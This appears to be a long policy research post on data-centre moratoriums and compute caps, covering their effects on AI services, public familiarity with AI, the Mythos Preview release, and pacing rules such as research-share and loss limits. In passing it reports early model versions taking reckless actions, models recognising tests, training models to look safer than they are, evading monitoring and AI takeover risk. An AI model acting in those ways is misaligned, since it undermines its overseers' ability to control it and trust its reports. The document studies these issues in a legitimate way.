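Tests of dangerous capabilities are also getting more expensive. In a study of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, Britain's AI Security Institute found that AI agents needed more tokens to solve longer tasks. A tester with a fixed budget will therefore run out on those tasks first and may conclude that a model is weaker than it is. A shortage of computing power makes this mistake more likely, and a lab could then release a model that it should have held back.

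Filters that check requests for misuse use compute on every request. If filters took 5% of the compute for services, the example lab could switch them off and recover 2 of the 10 units its customers had lost. A serious incident would probably harm the lab more than losing those 2 units, so I expect labs would make filters use less compute before removing them. The bigger problem may be users who hit a cap and move to an open-weight model, because anyone running one on their own hardware can remove its safeguards. But scarcer and more expensive access would also prevent some misuse.

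### More AI inside the labs

When a lab protects its research from a compute shortage, a larger share of its AI runs where the public can't see it. In the example, research rises from 50% to 63% of the lab's compute. The lab has no more internal compute than it had planned, but fewer outsiders use its models and report problems, and the public's experience of AI may fall behind what the lab can do.

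Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that frontier companies publish how far they have automated their research. Such a rule would help with or without a limit on data centres, and would use almost no compute.

This drawback also depends on how labs divide the shortage of computing power between research and services. If they cut both by the same proportion, internal use keeps the same share of a smaller total, and an outsider concerned about secret AI research would be slightly better off.

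### The dispute among safety advocates

One objection to the Sanders bill is that it could lead voters and politicians to associate AI safety with other arguments against data centres. Much of the opposition to data centres rests on claims about water and electricity, some of which are weak. Critics could then dismiss later safety laws as environmentalism under another name. Purser also worries that a moratorium led by progressives could turn safety into a left-wing cause when it needs support from both parties.

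Sen. Bernie Sanders has given these critics some evidence. *Yes, We Need a Moratorium on Data Center Construction*, published by his office in February, began with land, water and electricity before turning to jobs. The March announcement of the bill put more emphasis on AI and described the aim as a pause in development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The bill itself still combines safety reviews with conditions on electricity bills and union labour.

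Masley's more practical objection is that limits mainly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users while frontier training carries on. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state delays AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if developers build none of the blocked sites elsewhere. (Texas would surely be an exception, since it has close to 30% of the US capacity due in 2028.) He also fears that politicians will take credit for a moratorium and then feel no need to regulate the models. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* treats broad bans on data centres as a risk to plan for, and recommends preparing for automated research partly to avoid a backlash that leads to such bans.

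Some on the left also doubt moratoriums, but for other reasons. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* argues that moratoriums won't bring democratic control of AI and would probably concentrate wealth further.

Supporters answer that politics works through coalitions. A reader who replied to Purser compared the bill to the movement for more housing, which unites developers, young renters and socialists who agree on little else. People who come to a meeting about their electricity costs may listen to someone who first takes those costs seriously. A national halt would also signal to other governments, and to researchers choosing a career, that the United States considers the technology dangerous. I find the coalition argument plausible but untested, and it would be considerably stronger if the new Congress passed a law on frontier models with the votes of members who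 had campaigned against data centres.

Krueger wants to use the momentum but says a moratorium on data centres "isn't enough". He and 26 co-authors propose that chipmakers stop producing chips that can train models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. In principle, this would avoid the choice between public services and slower research, but it would require control over nearly all the world's advanced chips. They estimate that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing advanced chips.

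Carlsmith falls between these camps. He thinks governments should develop the ability to slow AI down, and that even a limited or temporary slowdown can be valuable. But he doesn't think it makes sense to pause once and then return to the race. He prefers rules that apply again at each new level of capability and give developers a way to show that they can safely continue. He also opposes abandoning alignment research to campaign only for a ban, and worries that international restraint could give too much power to one government or project.

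By his standard, an ordinary data-centre moratorium is crude. A company cannot earn an exemption from New York's pause by showing that its models are safe. The Sanders bill comes closer, since it would require federal review of AI products before release, but its halt would end once Congress passed the required laws, even if no system had met a safety standard.

### Whether a few weeks are worth it

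The example lab gets a different exchange of services for delay depending on what it protects:

| What the lab protects | Services lost | Software progress lost in a year | Research share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 40% | none | 63% |
| Neither | 20% | about 5 weeks | 50% |
| Services | none | about 11 weeks | 38% |

Carlsmith offers a rough test of whether a delay is worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. For a five-week delay, the threshold is about a tenth of that, 0.01 to 0.1 points.

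Lost services raise the threshold very little. If the lab were Anthropic, a fifth of its revenue at the third-quarter rate would be about $14 billion a year. Even if users lost $50 billion, that would equal 5,000 lives at $10 million a life, a little less than the value US regulators typically use. That is fewer than one in a million people. If five weeks reduced the risk of extinction by even 0.01 percentage points, the benefit would outweigh the loss.

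By the same arithmetic, the limit would be a terrible policy if it raised the risk by 0.01 points, through an overhang or a rushed race with China, even if nobody lost any services. The case for the limit therefore depends much more on whether the delay makes AI safer at all than on what customers lose.

A five-week delay spread over a year is easy to waste, because the lab works a little more slowly all year and nobody gets a five-week break in which to finish a safety test or pass a law. If the lab's rivals don't slow down as well, frontier progress may not be delayed at all.

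The economist Raghuram Rajan gives a reason to think the public would lose little for now if frontier research slowed. In Tageblatt's *Was für eine Atempause beim Bau von Rechenzentren spricht* (2026), which argues for a pause in data-centre building, he observes that AI can solve a version of a famous mathematical problem, but his bank still has no reliable chatbot to sort out a money transfer. Most businesses aren't yet making full use of the models they already have. If he is right, the bottom row of the table is the best outcome for safety and for most users, and the top row is the worst, because customers lose 40% of their services and the frontier isn't delayed at all. A limit on buildings lets the lab choose between these outcomes, but a rule on research compute would not.

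## Whether limits reduce public familiarity with AI

Masley also worries about what a shortage would do to public understanding. If limits make AI services scarce while training carries on, he writes, the public's "hands-on sense" of what models can do will fall further behind the models. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A limit makes AI services scarcer or more expensive.
2. Fewer people use capable models.
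3. Voters, officials and outside researchers then know less about what AI can do.
4. They judge its risks less well.

The second step is doubtful for ordinary chatbots and more plausible for agents. The last two steps are hard to check because people tend to conflate using AI, being relaxed about it and understanding it.

### The case for gradual release

AI companies have long used a similar argument for releasing their models. OpenAI argues in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI, which it defines as AI generally smarter than humans) is better than a sudden one. It says that releasing successively more powerful systems lets people experience the benefits and drawbacks of each, and gives governments time to write rules. The company also learns from each release, which it considers important because most expert predictions about AI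 have been wrong so far.

OpenAI sells access to its models, so the argument suits its business. But the company also said it would significantly change its plans if releases did too much to empower malicious actors, disrupt society or speed up an unsafe race. By 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was increasingly worried about how to release more capable models responsibly, and expected them to need more "granular" deployment, according to Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024).

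Masley applies the argument to data centres. He started writing about AI's environmental effects partly because he kept meeting people who had never tried a chatbot, almost always because they thought chatbots were terrible for the environment. He thinks the easiest way to see why advanced AI might be dangerous is to watch how quickly the models improve, which these people never do. If he is right, a campaign against data centres can reduce familiarity with AI even if it doesn't stop any from being built. In *The Case for Building Data Centers in Your Community*, Bauschard expects companies to build the largest AI systems whatever a county decides, so the open question is whether they build enough for everyone to benefit.

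OpenAI, however, bases its argument on the pace of releases and says little about how many people need to use each model. The same document suggests that the most advanced developers may at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. A limit that slows frontier development gives people longer to get used to each generation of models. So a limit widens the gap between the models the public knows and the most advanced ones only if it holds back public services more than research.

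The example lab shows how much this depends on what the lab protects. If capacity to run AI agents keeps growing at its recent pace, a 20% cut leaves services about eight weeks behind where they would have been, and a 40% cut leaves them about 17 weeks behind. The research delays below are the earlier estimates for a one-year shortage.

| What the lab protects | Services set back | Software progress set back | Gap between public and frontier |
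|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 17 weeks | none | 17 weeks wider |
| Neither | 8 weeks | 5 weeks | 3 weeks wider |
| Services | none | 11 weeks | 11 weeks narrower |

The last column is crude, because it assumes that public experience keeps pace with the capacity to serve customers. But it shows that Masley's argument holds only if labs protect their research from the shortage. If they divide the shortage evenly between research and customers, the effect on familiarity is small, and if they protect their customers instead, the effect reverses.

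### Fewer users or weaker models

Ordinary chatbot use takes little compute. Suppose a billion people each get 50 replies a week, at 1,000 tokens a reply. That averages about 83 million tokens a second. Epoch AI estimates that the world's newest Nvidia chips could have generated 20 billion a second for short requests at the end of 2025, so this use would take about 0.4% of their capacity. If reasoning made the models write ten times as many tokens, the share would be about 4%. Bigger models and busy hours would raise it, but a 20% shortfall in compute would not force companies to turn away a fifth of their users.

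Under data-centre limits, AI companies might turn away some users. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in April 2026 but only a little over 50 million subscribers (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). Roughly 17 out of 18 users paid nothing, which makes them an easy group to limit. But their chats take little compute to serve, and some of them will subscribe later. Companies can save compute and keep these users by giving them a smaller model.

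During the 2026 shortage, companies mostly capped heavy use and steered people towards smaller models. A data-centre limit would probably have much the same effect. About as many people would use AI, but fewer would use the strongest models for long tasks.

That is still a loss of familiarity, because someone who asks a free chatbot for a recipe learns very little about an agent that can work on a program for hours. Outside researchers could lose the most, because they need many long runs on the best models to study how agents behave, and a shortage raises the price of those runs. A university team might afford only ten runs of an experiment that needs a thousand.

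### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest recent gap between public and internal models arose without a data-centre limit. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it would not make it generally available. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before most outsiders knew what the model could do.

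Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision to restrict Mythos Preview largely to the model's hacking skills. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders could use that ability to fix software, but attackers could use it too. Anthropic therefore gave access to partners that maintain important software, on the condition that they use the model only for cybersecurity work. The company judged general release too risky for the time being, although this was not a requirement of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

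Others suspected that Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos because it was short of compute. Mythos was a larger and more expensive model, and Nolan reports that Anthropic was suffering outages and limiting its existing customers at peak hours at the time. In an internal memo first reported by CNBC, OpenAI's revenue chief called Anthropic's failure to secure enough compute a "strategic misstep". The memo came from a competitor and is not evidence about why Anthropic restricted this model.

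The security reason has better support. By June, the roughly 50 partners Anthropic initially gave access to had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison, who was not among the partners, found the risks credible and thought giving trusted security teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. A shortage may have made the decision easier, since Anthropic would have struggled to serve such a model to everyone, but no public evidence shows that it was the reason.

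The timing of the wider release doesn't settle the matter either, because more compute and better safeguards arrived at about the same time. Anthropic gained compute by leasing Colossus 1 in May. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations and wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Perhaps the safeguards were nearly ready on 2 June.

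The public then had Fable 5 for three days. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, put Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, under export controls that covered every foreign person, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic responded by cutting off all customers. Camille Stewart Gloster warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that the suspension would cut short an early period of cybersecurity experiments. Security rules can evidently remove a model from public use much faster than a shortage of data centres can.

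People outside Anthropic could still learn a good deal about Mythos Preview in April. Its system card, which is more than 240 pages long, covers hacking, biological weapons, misaligned behaviour and signs that the model knew it was being tested. Anthropic also gave the model to external testers, including government organisations, to assess risks such as loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company called it the best-aligned model it had trained, but disclosed that early internal versions had taken some reckless actions. It also concluded that AI was not yet dramatically speeding up its research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

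A subscriber with full access would have struggled to discover most of this by chatting with the model. But outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's account or find problems the company had missed. Even the partners, who had access only for security work, couldn't freely explore the model's other abilities.

### What people learn from using AI

Everyday products can give people a false picture of the frontier. In March and April 2026, while Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview, many customers thought Claude was getting worse. An executive at the chipmaker AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic eventually traced the decline to three changes to the product:

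- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the model keep discarding its earlier reasoning.
- On 16 April it told the model to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools.

Anthropic had fixed all three by 20 April. A programmer who judged AI progress by Claude Code that spring could easily have concluded that progress had stalled, even though Anthropic measured one of its largest jumps in capability in those same weeks.

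Safeguards also hide the abilities that most worry governments. If Fable 5's safeguards work, ordinary users never see it break into a computer system or give dangerous biological advice, and they may reasonably conclude that it can't. People therefore learn little about these risks from wider access unless testers can examine the model without its safeguards and publish what they find.

Heavy use of AI doesn't produce agreement even among experts. Anthropic's research staff reported a much larger productivity gain from Mythos Preview than Greenblatt, an outsider, found believable. The staff had the best access to the model but may still have been badly wrong about something as familiar as their own output. Alternatively, Greenblatt may have been wrong because he lacked their experience, as the familiarity argument would lead us to expect.

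Regular use may also make people complacent. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful once in every 100,000 tasks. Someone who gives it 20 tasks on each of 250 working days a year has a 95% chance of seeing no such failure that year, and will come to trust it. A million such users would together see about 50,000 failures. Mass use therefore produces information about rare dangers, but hardly any users learn it unless somebody collects the reports. A 40% cut in use would still leave about 30,000 failures to learn from, so for this kind of risk, good incident reporting matters far more than the number of users.

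Masley's argument is stronger when applied to people who think AI is useless. He worries that exaggerated claims about water and energy encourage the belief that AI is fake, since it is hard to see a model as both a pointless waste and a powerful technology. A few hours with a good model could change the mind of someone who thinks AI can't write a working program. A regular user would learn less from those hours about how an agent behaves unsupervised.

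### Use and concern in polls

Polls can show whether people are worried about AI more easily than whether their worry is justified. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, a news article on Senator Sanders' website, cites a poll in which half of US adults in June 2025 were more concerned than excited about the increasing use of AI in daily life. That figure combines people who use AI every day with people who have never tried it.

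The trend over time also doesn't support the idea that familiarity reassures people. AI use has grown enormously, yet Brookings describes a continuing decline in public trust in AI and big technology companies. Users might be discovering real problems, or people might be reacting to news about job losses and powerful companies. Either way, trust in AI doesn't necessarily rise with understanding of it.

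Suppose a survey did find that people who use AI worry about it less. Use might still have had no effect on them, because people who like technology are more likely to use AI in the first place. Take 500 enthusiasts, of whom 80% use AI and 30% are concerned, and 500 sceptics, of whom 40% use it and 70% are concerned. Assume that within each group, users and non-users are equally concerned. The survey would then show this:

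| | People | Concerned | Share concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 600 | 260 | 43% |
| Non-users | 400 | 240 | 60% |

AI users appear 17 points less concerned, although using AI hasn't changed anyone's mind. Concern can also reduce use, as with the people Masley met who avoided chatbots for environmental reasons.

An experiment that gave AI to randomly chosen people would solve this problem, but a change in their concern wouldn't show whether their judgement had improved. Concern might fall because people corrected an exaggerated fear or because they stopped noticing a real danger, and it might rise because they saw how capable the models are or because the product they used was buggy. To measure judgement, researchers need questions with answers they can check, such as whether a model can complete a particular task or how often it cheats on a test.

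### Informing the public without mass use

AI companies and independent testers could publish evaluations, incident reports and audits that help people judge models they will never use, just as voters who have never used a nuclear reactor can read an accident report. The public learned more about AI's effect on research from METR's assessment of Anthropic than it could have from talking to chatbots. Anthropic's redactions show the weakness of relying on such publications, because the company decided how much of the best evidence outsiders could see.

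AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that many companies have begun sharing risk information with METR. It also recommends that companies share three things users can't observe directly: details of safety incidents, how they divide their compute, and whether they trained their models to appear safer than they are.

Regular reports on how labs use their compute would reveal part of what happens inside the labs. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies publish such reports and that outside auditors verify them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of a company that uses 19% of its compute to serve customers and 64% to make its models more capable. A voter who saw real figures like these would learn that most of the company's AI work was out of public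 view, but would still need evaluations to learn what the hidden models could do.

Public access still has the big advantage that nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. Millions of users try things that professional testers never think of, and a company can't redact their experiences. The AI Futures Project, which wants to slow frontier development, also values early public access. It favours a rule that labs may automate their research only with older models, partly because the public would then probably get new models before labs could use them to automate research. The order was reversed with Mythos Preview, which staff had about 15 weeks before the public got its first comparable model, Fable 5.

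Officials depend on consumer services even less than voters do. Government organisations tested Mythos Preview while the public had no access to it, and Masley notes that the government ordered the June cut-off because of the models' cybersecurity capabilities. Legislators and local officials without their own testers are in a weaker position. They could use public evaluations, but only if someone explained how the results applied to the rule they were considering.

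### What people learn from data-centre disputes

A fight over a data centre may also introduce people to AI risk. Sanders deliberately raised the subject in the video announcing his bill, warning that AI could become smarter than people and escape human control. The bill, *AI Data Center Moratorium* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders), quotes a 2023 open letter that asked labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A local official who opens the bill to read about electricity prices will also find arguments about superintelligence.

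*Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* opposes the moratorium but describes a good outcome in which the bill fails after making a pause in AI development a respectable idea and alerting Washington to the risks. Purser writes in Asterisk that the bill might push Republicans to think more seriously about AI or prompt Democrats to draft better proposals.

The evidence for this effect is weak so far. In Annenberg's polling, opposition to local data centres grew this year while people's expectations of AI barely changed. People at a county hearing on noise and groundwater have no particular reason to discuss what AI agents can do. Brookings wants officials to use moratoriums to collect data and technology firms to educate the public, but the data it discusses are mainly about electricity, water and pollution. A pause would do more for public understanding of AI if it also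 required companies to report on their models.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could test the last two steps of the familiarity argument by randomly assigning people to four groups for six months. One group would get a subscription to the best public agents and some training in using them. Another would get only a basic chatbot. A third would get a short monthly briefing based on evaluations and incident reports, and the last would get nothing. People in every group could still use whatever AI they already had, so the experiment would measure the effect of extra access or information.

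The researchers would first run the strongest models they could get, including unreleased ones if labs agreed, on a set of tasks such as finding a software flaw or planning an experiment. Participants would then predict which tasks the models could complete and how often the models would cheat or cause damage. The researchers would count overestimates and underestimates separately, because an average could hide people switching from one to the other. They could also ask participants for forecasts and score them a year later.

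A study with about 1,600 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in correct answers to a single question. Giving one group a $100-a-month subscription for six months would cost just under $1 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of a data centre. A smaller parallel study could recruit legislators' staff, whose understanding of AI affects the rules more than a typical voter's does.

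If the agent group learned much more than everyone else, a limit that reduced access to agents would harm public judgement. If the chatbot group did just as well, a limit that left basic chatbots available would do little harm. If the briefing worked best, governments could make up for lost familiarity by paying for evaluations and explaining them.

Analysts can learn how a limit changes access only from the companies' records, not from the experiment. Labs would have to publish how many people used each model, and for how long, before and after a shortage. An analyst could then combine those figures with the experiment's results to estimate how much a particular limit would reduce public understanding, and compare that loss with what people would gain from slower progress at the frontier.

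## Matching the limit to its purpose

A county that wants less noise and a senator who wants slower AI may both vote for a data-centre moratorium, but a different rule could serve each of them better. The county can reduce noise without reducing compute. A moratorium is less suited to the senator's goal because it would let labs protect their frontier research by rationing compute for everyone else.

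### Rules for local harm and electricity bills

If residents object to noise, fumes or water use, officials can limit those things directly. A county might cap the noise level at the nearest house or the amount of water a site takes from the local supply. A developer can often comply by changing the equipment, for instance by choosing chillers that reuse their water. The site still opens, and AI users lose almost nothing. A minimum distance from homes may rule out a particular plot, but the developer can build on another one, and users won't notice where it is. However, if enough counties adopted standards too strict for anyone to meet, developers would run out of good sites.

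Electricity bills are a regional problem, so a tariff suits them better than a siting rule. A tariff also has little effect on AI services. Even if OpenAI alone paid the full amount of about $3.5 billion a year in extra transmission costs that Senator Heinrich's office expects, the bill would equal 7% of what the company planned to spend on compute in 2026. By contrast, cutting the industry's services by 20% would raise prices by roughly 25% to 56% if the elasticity of demand is between 0.5 and 1.

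Officials could also require developers to supply their own power. A gas plant adds about $5 billion per gigawatt, nearly a fifth of the Abilene campus's cost per gigawatt, but the three-to-four-year wait for large turbines could hurt AI services more than the expense. Neighbours may also avoid higher bills but get dirtier air, as in Memphis. The requirement therefore needs an emissions limit, and it makes most sense where the grid has no spare capacity.

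A pause serves local purposes mainly when officials need time to write such rules. It does less damage to AI services if it has a fixed end date and lets through projects that already meet the planned standards.

### Slowing research with a building freeze

Suppose a government wants the example lab to cut its capabilities research, the work that makes models more powerful, from 45 units of compute to 15. The lab had planned to use another 50 units for customers and 5 for safety research. If the lab cuts every use in proportion, a building freeze would have to remove two-thirds of its compute, leaving about 17 units for customers and fewer than 2 for safety research. A rule that capped capabilities research at 15% of compute would leave 85 of the lab's 100 units for everything else.

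By Greenblatt's formula, the lab loses about 20 weeks of software progress a year in both cases, or 35 if its AI labour shrinks as much as its compute. The cap could also take effect within weeks, because the lab only has to reassign its chips, while a freeze on permits takes more than a year to affect compute.

### Training-compute thresholds

Existing rules aimed at training mostly count the calculations used to train a single model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) quotes the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Crossing the threshold triggers extra obligations for the developer but doesn't stop the training.

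*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the Act with a since-revoked US executive order, which required reports above 10^26 training calculations, and with Britain's emerging voluntary code. None of the three covers inference. A developer can therefore stay under a training threshold by training a smaller model and letting it make many attempts at each question or reason for longer. Ansari suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training calculations might then take only 10^24. Developers can also stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or enlarging a model they have already trained.

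The revoked American threshold would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, because they took under 10^26 calculations to train. A threshold on individual models also leaves out most of the experiments that lead to them. Ansari still considers thresholds a useful first screen for models that deserve closer attention.

Turning a threshold into a ban on larger training runs would let better methods accumulate unused, and Lifland warns that rivals could steal them in the meantime.

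### Capping the research share

In November 2026 Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposed a cap on the share of compute that a company spends on capabilities research. Before anyone can enforce a cap, companies have to show how they use their chips, in four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip, the hours, the data and any model involved. The log also records whether the output feeds into training.
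2. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much compute was idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its likely error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it counted as non-capabilities work.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

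Larsen and Dean want false reports to carry real liability, for example by making the totals part of a company's financial disclosures.

The company then moves compute out of capabilities research. Their invented example looks like this:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer work used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
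| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Their main estimate uses a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027. They "roughly estimate" that this would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid feedback loop in which AI builds better AI) by a year. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to set up a more durable arrangement, such as an international agreement.

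Greenblatt's formula provides a check on the one-year figure. Going from 66% to 15% cuts capabilities compute by a factor of 4.4. If labour stayed the same, progress would run at about half its normal pace, so a milestone a year away would take about two years.

But the company's total compute keeps growing under the cap. If it triples every year, 15% of the total after about 16 months will equal 66% of the original total, so the company should never fall much more than 16 months behind. A year's delay is plausible but towards the upper end of what this cap could achieve, because the example lab starts at 45% and could fall at most about a year behind. The estimate also assumes that little capabilities research carries on under another name. When the AI Futures Project modelled a similar rule in August, it assumed that safety research would contribute as much to capabilities as another 5%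 of compute.

### Classifying and verifying research

Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities toward the cap, even if it also improves safety. This makes the cap harder to evade, but it also puts a good deal of safety research under it. For example, a method for catching errors in a model's reasoning also makes the model more useful. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give.

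In August the AI Futures Project suggested a way round the problem. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. If a company secretly used the safety share for capabilities research, it would have to publish nearly all of that work, and its rivals could use it. But companies would keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which could make the experiments less relevant to real models.

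A company could still cheat by renting chips that its auditor doesn't know about, or by paying an outside firm to run experiments and send back the results. Some customers' contracts forbid the company from keeping transcripts, so an auditor can't check what the chips serving those customers were doing. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, though they argue that stronger auditing could bring the error down to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

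Views differ on whether verification tools are ready. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among what inspectors could verify then or in the near future. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, writes that the technical tools aren't ready, and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. He is describing verification between countries that don't trust each other. An American auditor who has a staff pass and can question employees has a much easier task, so a domestic cap could probably start sooner than a treaty.

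Some checks would be too narrow even if they worked perfectly. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the example of proving that a set of chips performs only inference, which wouldn't show whether the answers were later used to train a new model.

### Other objections to the cap

A cap creates an overhang that a building limit mostly doesn't. Because the chips are already running, the example lab could go from 15 units of capabilities research back to 45 almost at once if the rule lapsed. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept this but argue that ending the cap gradually would soften the jump.

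A constant cap also causes most of its delay while models are still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would prefer the delay to come later, when mistakes are more dangerous and better models can help with safety work. For the long term, it prefers a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. Such a rule would be difficult to run because companies would press the assessors for low estimates. The Institute for Progress (IFP) also favours a conditional rule, under which compute would move towards inference and new applications only if automated research crossed a risk threshold.

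The compute for safety research may also not have to come from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who can take it from customers instead. In the paper's baseline, early safety work with compute taken from customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research. Which source does less harm depends on how much customers would gain from the finished frontier models. If they would gain a lot, delaying those models hurts them more than a temporary loss of service. The result depends heavily on how quickly extra safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

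The usual objection about China is weaker against a cap than against a building freeze, because American companies could keep adding chips. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the American advantage in AI compute at nine to one. If American developers used 15% of their compute for capabilities research and Chinese developers used 66%, the Americans would still be using about twice as much. At the ratio of roughly five to one implied by the Carnegie estimates, the two would be about level. China would be ahead if it pooled its compute while American companies kept working separately.

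### Pacing by pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit based on what training produces instead of the compute it uses. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, *e* raised to the power of the loss.

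Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record and argued for a measure that developers could share. Companies would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit also covers gains from better algorithms and data.

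Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and listing three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The measure misses reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports losses of about 0.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3. OpenAI's longer record supports Kaplan here. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference between the pretraining of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

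Developers can also game the measure by changing how they train so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. In an extreme case described by Larsen and colleagues, a company builds a model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z, which makes the loss infinite. An auditor would notice this trick, but might struggle to tell a subtler one from an honest change of method.

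Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Anthropic's post, as reported in Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), labs could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train, which would create an overhang of unused methods.

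Kaplan would keep loss as one of several measures. He would also measure the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and he would have outside auditors in the labs check the numbers. He links these measures to Amodei's proposal that labs wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research.

Larsen and colleagues support a loss limit despite its gaps because it would set a standard that companies could extend later. But they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a loss limit on its own would come too late.

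### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | AI services | Frontier research | Local harm | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, water and distance standards | Little effect | Little effect | Reduces it directly | Easy: inspect the site |
| Grid tariff | Slightly higher costs | Little effect | Helps with bills only | Easy: read the meter |
| On-site power duty | Some delay | Some delay | Helps with bills, may worsen the air | Easy |
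| Building freeze | Falls if the lab protects research | Falls if the lab protects services | Prevents new harm, leaves existing sites | Easy: buildings are visible |
| Training-compute threshold | Little effect | Adds duties, little delay | None | Moderate: needs company records |
| Cap on research share | More compute | Large slowdown | None | Hard: needs auditors inside |
| Loss limit | Little direct effect | Slows pretraining only | None | Hard: needs a shared test and auditors |

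No option in the table does well in every column, so a government with both aims needs two rules. Tariffs and local standards would deal with most neighbours' complaints with little harm to AI users, and a cap on research would slow the frontier while expanding AI services. The building freeze's one real advantage is that officials can enforce it without trusting the companies' records, so it is a reasonable fallback if labs refuse to admit auditors. A limit on total capacity would also stop a research cap from loosening as companies add chips.

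### What to track after a limit begins

Officials should start collecting figures before the limit takes effect, because most of them were already changing quickly.

The first measure is how many gigawatts are delayed, because this shows how much capacity the limit could remove. If many gigawatts are late but nothing else changes over the next two years, companies have probably found other sites or were short of chips anyway.

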